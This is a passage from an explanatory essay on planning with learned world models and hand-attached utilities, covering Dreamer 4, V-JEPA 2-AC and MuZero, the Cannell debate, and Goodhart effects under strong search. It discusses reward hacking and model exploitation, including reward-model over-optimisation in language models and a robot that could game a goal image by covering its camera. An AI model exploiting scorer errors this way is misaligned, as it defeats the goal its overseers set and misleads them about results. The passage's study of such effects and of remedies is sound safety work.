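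The reward labels can change the transformer before Hafner and colleagues freeze it, so it can learn distinctions that the tasks require. They found that continuing to train the whole transformer in the last phase brought only small additional benefits. However, the network that compresses the images is already frozen by the second phase, so the reward labels can't restore a detail that it has lost.

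Two precautions keep the goals from distorting the world model's predictions. The first is to hide the task input from the part of the transformer that predicts the game, while letting the policy and reward outputs use it. Otherwise the model might learn that players whose task is to mine diamonds usually find some, and then predict diamonds because of the task instead of the player's actions.

The second concerns the choice of recordings. Half the training data consists of sequences in which a player completes one of the tasks, because successes are otherwise rare. Hafner and colleagues train the policy to imitate these sequences, but they train the game predictions only on the other half, an ordinary sample of play, to avoid "optimistic generations", imagined futures that go well too often. Someone who oversamples recordings of diamond tools to train a readout should likewise train the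 dynamics function only on an ordinary sample.

Practice in imagination improved the agent most on the harder steps. In 1,000 hour-long test games, it made an iron pickaxe in 29% of games, up from 16.9% before this phase, and found diamonds in 0.7%, up from none. It was the first agent to get diamonds in Minecraft using only recorded data.

During the test games, a fixed list of 25 tasks guides Dreamer 4, starting with mining ten logs and ending with mining diamonds, so it does not work out the route from a single final goal. None of its 20 training tasks involves making a diamond tool. Its reward output is a learned estimate of whether a labelled event has happened, whereas Cannell's recipe applies a handwritten formula to a variable in the model.

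Most of the recordings need not include the player's actions. A model given actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours achieved 85% of the possible improvement in prediction on one measure of image accuracy and all of it on another. Designers could therefore use ordinary video to supply much of a world model's knowledge and put more effort into labelling the variable that the utility depends on.

### Planning toward a picture of the goal

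A designer can avoid writing a formula by giving the agent a picture of the desired result. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes V-JEPA 2-AC, a robot-arm controller that works this way. Its encoder learned from over a million hours of internet video by predicting the latent representation of missing parts of each clip rather than their pixels. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a second network to predict how the latent state changes when the arm moves. This training used about 62 hours of robot video, with no rewards, task descriptions or information about which attempts had succeeded.

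To choose a movement, the controller encodes the current camera image as *z* and the goal image as *z_g*. It then looks for the sequence of *T* actions that minimises

$$\mathcal{E}(a_{1:T}) = \big\lVert P(a_{1:T};\, s, z) - z_g \big\rVert_1$$

where *P* is the predicted latent state after the last action and *s* is the arm's present position. The double bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of numbers. The specified utility is therefore the negative of this distance.

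The planner draws many action sequences at random instead of building a tree. It unrolls the model for each sequence and keeps those that end closest to the goal. It then draws new sequences similar to the best ones and repeats this several times. The arm carries out only the first action before the planner starts again from a new camera image. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), planning takes about 16 seconds per action, compared with about 4 minutes for a comparable model that generates pixels.

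V-JEPA 2-AC has no learned reward, value or policy, so a new goal image takes effect immediately. The encoder is frozen, so the goal's encoding stays the same throughout. But the planner can't plan toward details that the encoder ignores, and without a value function it can't account for anything after its last imagined step.

A goal image is also a crude way to state a preference, because the distance includes everything in the picture. V-JEPA 2-AC divides each image into 256 patches. Suppose that a cup covers 4 of them and the arm covers 20, and that each patch affects only its own part of the encoding. If the cup is in the wrong place, 8 patches differ from the goal: the 4 where it is and the 4 where it should be. If the arm is in the wrong place, 40 patches differ, so a misplaced arm adds five times as much to the distance as a misplaced cup. The distance is also the same whether the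 cup is 10 or 50 centimetres from its target, so the planner can't use it to work out which way to move the cup.

Real encodings are less local than this, but *Slot-JEPA* (2026) reports a similar problem in robot-arm experiments. Distances that compare encodings point by point gave weak guidance far from the goal. Even when calculated from real observations, these distances tracked the arm's distance from its target less closely than an object-based measure did, so more accurate predictions alone would not have solved the problem. Using a better predictor with the same encoding and goal distance still raised the success rate from 35.2% to 58.3%.

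*RoboJEPA* (2026) keeps V-JEPA's frozen encoder and the same style of planning, but trains the predictor on a much larger mixture of robot demonstrations. Because the training data differ, its results are not directly comparable with those of V-JEPA 2-AC.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* that predicting latent states doesn't by itself encourage a model to keep the information that control requires. They added two training signals. One makes the model identify the action that led from one latent state to the next, and the other ties pairs of latent states to the robot's measured position and motion. The resulting agent succeeded in 98% of attempts at the block-pushing task PushT and 87% at a cube-moving task. Adding the physical measurements to the action signal improved planning in all four tasks.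 This further supports training on labelled quantities before attaching a goal.

A single goal image can't express "as many diamond tools as possible", since an image of nine tools sets the goal at nine. A robot that could cover its camera with the goal image would also get a perfect score. A designer could replace the distance to the goal image with a utility that uses a readout. *Physically Viable World Models* (2026) describes the score in V-JEPA 2-AC as a task-specific cost, usually but not always the distance to a goal. V-JEPA 2-AC would be convenient for testing Cannell's idea on short tasks, because it has no old values or policy to replace.

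### The objections to Cannell's recipe

The commenter objected that a training signal is not a utility function. Changing the signal will change a trained agent's goals in some way, but this isn't the same as writing an objective into the agent, and the commenter expected the difference to matter a great deal for a very intelligent system. Cannell replied that his utility function is written by hand and the model is perfect, so the learned parts could not cause problems.

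Whether the objection applies depends on what influences the agent's choices when it acts:

| Agent | What scores its plans when it acts | Other learned influences on the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Cannell's ideal planner, with a perfect model and unlimited computation | The specified utility | None |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | The distance to the goal image | None |
| MuZero with a specified utility | The utility and learned values | The policy prior |
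| Dreamer 4 | Nothing, because the policy acts directly | The policy |

The objection applies fully to Dreamer 4, which uses its reward output only to train the policy. Cannell's reply works for an ideal planner, but it works for MuZero only if the learned values and policy prior are also accurate. With a discount of 0.997 and a steady stream of utility, the first five steps of a plan account for only 1.5% of its return, so a search that looks five steps ahead takes the other 98.5% from the learned value function. A planner could in principle do without learned values, as Cannell says, but not over the 24,000 actions it takes to find a diamond.

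The commenter also worried about mesa-optimizers, learned components that pursue goals of their own. Cannell dismissed this as a "vague boogeyman" and asked where one would come from. His ideal planner has no learned policy or values in which one could arise. MuZero learns both a policy and values, although the commenter gave no specific reason to expect a mesa-optimizer there.

An untested proposal from another online discussion aims to tie the policy more closely to the utility. At random times during training, the agent would imagine having extra actions that push the latent state in random directions, and the results would be scored with the utility. These actions would keep changing, so the policy would have to learn which consequences have high utility instead of memorising useful actions. However, random pushes could produce latent states unlike any real situation, where neither the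 dynamics function nor the readout would be reliable.

The commenter also questioned why a concept of a diamond tool found in one model should still correctly score plans made by a much more intelligent agent. Cannell answered that the model is a copy of the game and doesn't have to become more intelligent. If the copy is exact, it will correctly predict the result of any plan, however clever.

This is a good answer if both the model and the readout are correct for every plan the agent might consider. For a trained MuZero, neither is likely to be. He and colleagues found that MuZero's model was least accurate for action sequences that the agent rarely chose. And if no labelled game had tools in a chest, the readout's count for such a game would be a guess.

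The commenter then explained that the objection was about the real world, where an agent might learn to do things that its original concept of a diamond doesn't cover. The objection came from an older thought experiment about a machine that makes as much diamond as possible. Cannell replied that he had been talking about Minecraft, and that someone would need to repeat all the steps for an agent entering a new domain. That person would have to notice that the domain had changed and label the new situations before the agent acted on the old readout. The commenter was assuming an agent that steers itself into new domains, and people might not get the chance to do this before such an agent acts.

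The commenter granted that extracting a good enough prediction of something people want would be a lot of progress toward specifying it as a goal. But if the prediction had to stay correct while very intelligent systems were acting in the world, the predictor itself would probably be dangerous, a concern that doesn't arise for a model of Minecraft.

They also disagreed about imperfect models. The commenter expected small differences between the model and the real world to add up when training pushes an agent hard toward a goal. Cannell pointed out that people and existing AI systems manage with imperfect models, and argued that errors in the model or the planning don't necessarily push an agent toward the wrong utility.

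The mine example partly supports him. Merging the rooms makes the agent miss every diamond, but it doesn't give the agent a new goal. An error in the readout can give it one. If the readout responds to anything pale blue, the planner will collect pale blue objects, and a stronger search will be better at finding them.

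## Checking that the attached utility holds up under strong search

Cannell's last argument was that errors in a learned model or in planning don't necessarily push an agent strongly toward a wrong utility. If he is right, a designer could attach a utility to an imperfect model and accept somewhat worse plans. But a planner picks the plan with the highest predicted utility, and a plan can score high because it is good or because the model or readout overrates it. Choosing plans because of such errors is called *model exploitation*. A longer search compares more plans, so it finds more good plans and more overrated ones.

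### How selection magnifies errors

Suppose a planner compares 100 equally good plans using a readout whose errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The planner picks the plan with the highest score, which on average overstates the plan's value by about 2.5. With 10,000 equally good plans, the average overstatement rises to about 3.9, but the chosen plan is no better.

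Real plans differ in quality. Suppose that true quality *V* and the error *X* are both normal and unrelated to each other, and that the planner sees only their sum, the score *U*. Measured from the average plan, the expected quality of a plan with a score of *u* is

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_X^2}\; u$$

where the σs are the standard deviations of quality and error. If these are equal, half of the chosen plan's apparent advantage is real. With both at 1, the best-looking of 100 plans has a score of about 3.5 and a true quality of about 1.8. The best-looking of 10,000 has a score of 5.4 and a quality of 2.7. The planner is more wrong about the plan it picks from the larger set, but the plan is also better. If the errors varied three times as much as quality, only a tenth of the advantage would be real, but searching would still help. In this case, Cannell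 is right.

### Rare but enormous errors

The result changes if a few errors are enormous. Suppose the errors are as before, except that in one plan out of 1,000 the readout wrongly adds anything from 10 to many thousands.

| Plans compared | True quality of the chosen plan, normal errors | True quality with rare misfires |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
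| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

If the search includes a misfire, the misfire determines which plan is chosen, and that plan is no better than average. A search over 10,000 plans almost always includes a misfire.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version, assuming that the errors are unrelated to quality. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if its extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. If the errors are heavy-tailed and their tail is sufficiently heavier than that of quality, the average quality of plans scoring above a threshold falls back to that of an ordinary plan as the threshold rises. If the errors have light enough tails and quality has no upper limit, average quality instead keeps rising with the threshold.

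When the errors are heavy-tailed, optimizing the score can even be counterproductive. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the score and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest-scoring options.

### Which case learned readouts resemble

The closest evidence on tails comes from *reward models*, which developers train to score language models' answers the way human judges would. Like a readout with a utility attached, a reward model is a learned scorer that another process optimises against. Kwa and colleagues used two reward models to score 30,000 random texts and 16,000 texts written by a language model. Most of the scores looked roughly normally distributed, though the larger model's scores on random text were harder to classify. The researchers also searched directly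 for high-scoring texts, but the gains were small and came from texts that a language model would almost never write. These results suggest light-tailed errors, although no search could cover more than a tiny fraction of possible texts.

A readout with a limited range can't have heavy-tailed errors. For example, if it estimates the fraction of a floor that is clean, on a scale from 0 to 1, it can't be wrong by more than 1. That doesn't make it safe, because if it gives the maximum score to a photograph of a clean floor, no plan that actually cleans the floor can score higher.

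Light tails are also not enough if the errors depend on the plan. Kwa and colleagues give an example where scores are exact for very good and very bad plans but noisy for mediocre ones, whose quality is between −1 and 1. If quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the noise a standard deviation of 2, roughly one plan in a thousand is a mediocre plan with a score above 6, while only one in a billion has a true quality that high. A planner that looks for very high scores therefore finds mediocre plans, however long it searches. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyses a case where worse options tend to have larger errors. In that case, quality falls toward zero as the score rises, and falls faster when the errors have a lighter tail.

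Learned readouts in a MuZero-style planner probably have light-tailed errors that depend on the plan. He et al. found this kind of dependence in MuZero's reward predictions, which were worse for unfamiliar action sequences. With such errors, the selection arithmetic doesn't guarantee that more search will help, so a designer has to test whether it does.

### Planners that search past a good plan

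Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested this directly in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*. They used published world models that plan toward a goal image by the same repeated sampling as V-JEPA 2-AC, with 300 action sequences in each of 30 rounds. After every round, they carried out the planner's current plan from the same starting point to see whether it worked.

| Task | Best success rate during the search | Success rate after 30 rounds | Share of solved problems that the final plan fails |
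|---|---|---|---|
| Wall (reaching a goal through a door) | 56% | 39% | 52% |
| Cube (moving a cube with a robot arm) | 68% | 64% | 16% |
| TwoRoom (another door task) | 80% | 77% | 7% |

The last column counts the problems that the planner had solved at some point in the search but no longer solved at the end. On Wall, success peaked after 11 rounds of search and fell to 28% after 60, even though the predicted distance to the goal kept shrinking.

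Of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, seven lost 14% to 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. The seven included both planning methods and all three families of world model that the researchers tested.

On Wall, the cause was a fault in the training data. The agent moved two units per unit of action in the images, but only one in the recorded positions. The model learned both rates and predicted only half the actual change in position for each action, so the planner chose actions that were too large. The model's error on held-out data looked normal, so an ordinary accuracy check would have missed the problem.

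Tian and colleagues also measured how much of the predicted difference between two plans carried over to the simulator. On Wall, the share was 85% after 10 rounds and 44% after 20. In the example with normal, unrelated errors, it would stay the same however long the search ran. The share may have fallen on Wall because the search narrows to very similar plans, so their true differences shrink while the model's errors don't.

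These results count against a strong reading of Cannell's claim. The goal stayed the same throughout, but an error in the model still led a longer search away from plans that worked. The results don't show an agent acquiring a new goal, since most of the failed plans ended in the wrong place. His claim also holds up better for planning errors than for model errors, because the weaker search did better on Wall.

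*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that some risk of this kind is unavoidable. It calls a model exploitable if one policy has a higher value than another in the model but a lower value in the real environment. If an agent can choose from all policies, or even from all nearly optimal ones, every model is exploitable unless it ranks those policies in exactly their true order or gives them all the same value. The proof assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that the reward function is correct.

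Many of these wrong rankings may be too small to matter, so the paper also works out how large they can be. Let δ be the model's worst error in the probability of any set of next states, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. The model can't misrank two policies by more than ε in both the model and reality as long as

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \;\le\; \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

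The left side is roughly the number of future steps that count. With a worst error of 1% and a discount of 0.9, the largest possible misranking is 0.83, out of a maximum return of 10. It rises to about 50 out of 100 with a discount of 0.99, and to about 256 out of 333 with 0.997, the discount MuZero uses for Atari. These are worst cases, but they show how quickly a small error can start to matter as the agent plans further ahead.

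### Over-optimisation of reward models

In language models, the simplest form of search is *best-of-N*, which draws *N* answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested this with a small language model on school mathematics problems. As *N* rose to 512, accuracy climbed to 79.3% and then fell to 71.5%. On a harder set of reasoning problems outside mathematics, it peaked at 17.3% and fell to 1.7%. The reward model tended to score long, detailed answers higher. In one case it ranked a wordy wrong answer first out of 1,000, and in another it ranked a short correct one 976th.

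More training data for the scorer makes a longer search worthwhile, but the returns diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the "true" judge. They trained much smaller ones on its preferences, with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and drew up to 8,192 answers per question. The best true reward they could reach grew roughly as

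$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* measures how far the optimised policy has moved from the original one. For best-of-N, *K* is approximately log *N* − 1, so the useful number of candidates grows with the amount of data. If the gain were exactly proportional to the square root of log *M*, then 500 times as much data, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, would raise it by only 40%.

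Aouad and colleagues compare their results to choosing among normally distributed options with noisy feedback, a setup close to the selection example above. Their judge was also a model, so the experiment doesn't test how well the small models captured what people want.

The basic pattern is older. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, also used a fixed reward model as the judge. The true reward rose at first and then fell as optimisation continued, and the peak varied smoothly with the size of the learned reward model. For reinforcement learning, they described the curve as

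$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where *d* is the square root of the distance from the original policy, and α and β depend on the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Kwa and colleagues think the fall in true reward comes from errors that depend on quality, since the reward models they examined appeared to have light tails.

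### Remedies and what they cost

Tian and colleagues tried several remedies on Wall, which makes their effects easy to compare:

| Change | Success rate | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | – |
| Keep actions within the range of the training data | 52% | Lower success on Cube and TwoRoom |
| Stop the search early | 56% | Needs measured results to choose the stopping point |
| Penalise plans on which five models disagree | 61% | Four more models to train and run |
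| Penalise plans whose actions don't match the predicted states | 76% | A small extra network and a weight to tune |
| Retrain the model on corrected labels | 82–85% | Someone has to find and correct the fault |

MuZero's policy prior already keeps the planner near the behaviour policy to some extent, and a designer can add a penalty for moving away from familiar behaviour. However, staying near the behaviour policy also makes the planner pass over unusual plans that are better. According to Yu and colleagues, such penalties are often too conservative because they treat all unusual answers alike, whether or not the reward model is wrong about them.

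Such a penalty can also fail completely if errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose an agent behaves normally except for one action in 1,000, to which the readout wrongly gives a score of a million. Its average score rises by 1,000, although its behaviour has hardly changed. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, a policy can score arbitrarily high while staying arbitrarily close to the original policy and being no more useful. Limiting the score to a fixed range prevents this, but it can distort the goal. For example, a trading program with capped rewards receives the same reward for every loss beyond the cap, however large.

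**Ensembles and pessimism.** An *ensemble* is a group of models trained separately. The planner can treat disagreement among the models as a sign of uncertainty and subtract it from a plan's score. This works poorly if the models share a fault, such as the wrong positions in the Wall data.

Yu and colleagues instead train one small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. Its error α is larger for unusual answers, so the program chooses the answer with the highest

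$$\hat r - \lambda\,\alpha$$

where *r̂* is the reward model's score and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With 512 candidates, this raised accuracy on the school mathematics problems from 71.5% to 81.1%. The extra computation per answer is about as much as the original scoring. On the harder problems, it raised accuracy from 1.7% to 11.0%, but ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer did better still, at 22.1%. Pessimism can limit the damage from a bad scorer, but it can't turn it into a good one.

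**Checking plans against their own predictions.** The most successful planning penalty on Wall used a small network to estimate the actions between two successive predicted states. The more this estimate differed from the planned actions, the lower the plan's score. The check added at most 3.1% to planning time. However, it brought no significant gain for planners that rarely lost good plans, and on one block-pushing task success fell from 67% to 52%. It also tests only the dynamics, so a plan would pass if the model predicted its outcome correctly but the readout scored that outcome too highly. Nobody has shown that the method works with MuZero's latent states.

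**Retraining on the planner's own plans.** A designer can carry out the highest-scoring plans, measure the results, and add them to the training data. This corrects the errors that those plans exposed. But the next search can exploit any that remain, so one round is rarely enough. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that repeatedly retraining reward models on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, with smaller gains each time. The labels also have to be correct. On Wall, further training with the original faulty labels reached only 42%.

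The designer can limit the search by allowing fewer simulations, looking fewer steps ahead or using a lower discount. This saves computation, but the planner may miss good plans, especially for distant goals such as making a diamond tool. Frequent replanning can make up for some of the loss, but not when the first mistake is irreversible. On Wall, a planner that stopped after 10 rounds and could make a second plan succeeded 88% of the time.

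### Testing the search budget

The right limit on search depends on the model, the readout and the utility, so a designer has to find it by testing. The test needs a measurement that doesn't rely on the model or the readout, such as the number of diamond tools recorded in the game's memory.

The designer fixes a set of starting situations and runs the search from each one with increasing budgets. For every budget, the agent carries out the chosen plan without replanning, and the designer compares the predicted utility with the measured one over the same number of steps. Suppose the averages for diamond tools are as follows:

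| Simulations | Predicted tools | Measured tools |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 200 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| 400 | 4.8 | 1.7 |

The search budget should increase only while the measured number is still rising. Here it stops rising at 100 simulations while the prediction continues to rise, so the limit should be 100. The prediction is too high at every budget, but this alone is no reason to stop, because selection causes a gap even when half of each improvement is real.

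An average can hide losses, because new successes may cancel them out. The designer should also count the situations the agent handles well with a small budget and badly with a larger one. Tian and colleagues suggest that about 50 problems are enough for a first test. With so few, a budget may score best by luck, so the designer should confirm the result on new situations.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that, under its assumptions, the true reward changes direction at most once as best-of-N and similar methods optimise harder. If the measured curve follows this pattern, a sustained fall after a rise means that the peak has passed. The pattern may not hold for tree search, although *Demystifying MuZero Planning* found that overly large trees made MuZero play worse in some games.

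A second test should let the agent replan as MuZero normally does. The test of single plans is still needed even if the agent does well here, because replanning can hide how often a search goes wrong. Both tests need repeating after every change to the model, readout or utility.

### When no independent measurement exists

The designer can't tell when to stop from the model's own numbers and needs an independent measurement. On the Wall task, Tian and colleagues tried to separate failing plans from working ones by their predicted distance to the goal. This scored 0.51, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Methods for detecting unfamiliar predicted states did little better, scoring at most 0.63 on any task. The planner had already selected plans whose predicted futures looked normal.

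The best option is usually to create a measurement, even an expensive one. A person could inspect a random sample of the kitchens the robot has cleaned, along with those that scored highest. If results take months, the designer can keep the search short until the first ones arrive.

If that is impossible, it can help to train a second readout on different labels and use it only to score plans the planner has already chosen. In the example with 100 equally good plans, the first readout makes the chosen plan look 2.5 better than the others. A second readout with unrelated errors would, on average, show no advantage. But if both readouts learned from photographs that show a false clean floor, they would make the same mistake. The second readout also stops being a useful check once the planner uses it to choose plans.

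If none of this is possible, a high predicted utility is not evidence that a plan is good. The designer should keep the planner close to behaviour whose results are known, use a small search budget, and have a person approve any plan that would be hard to undo.
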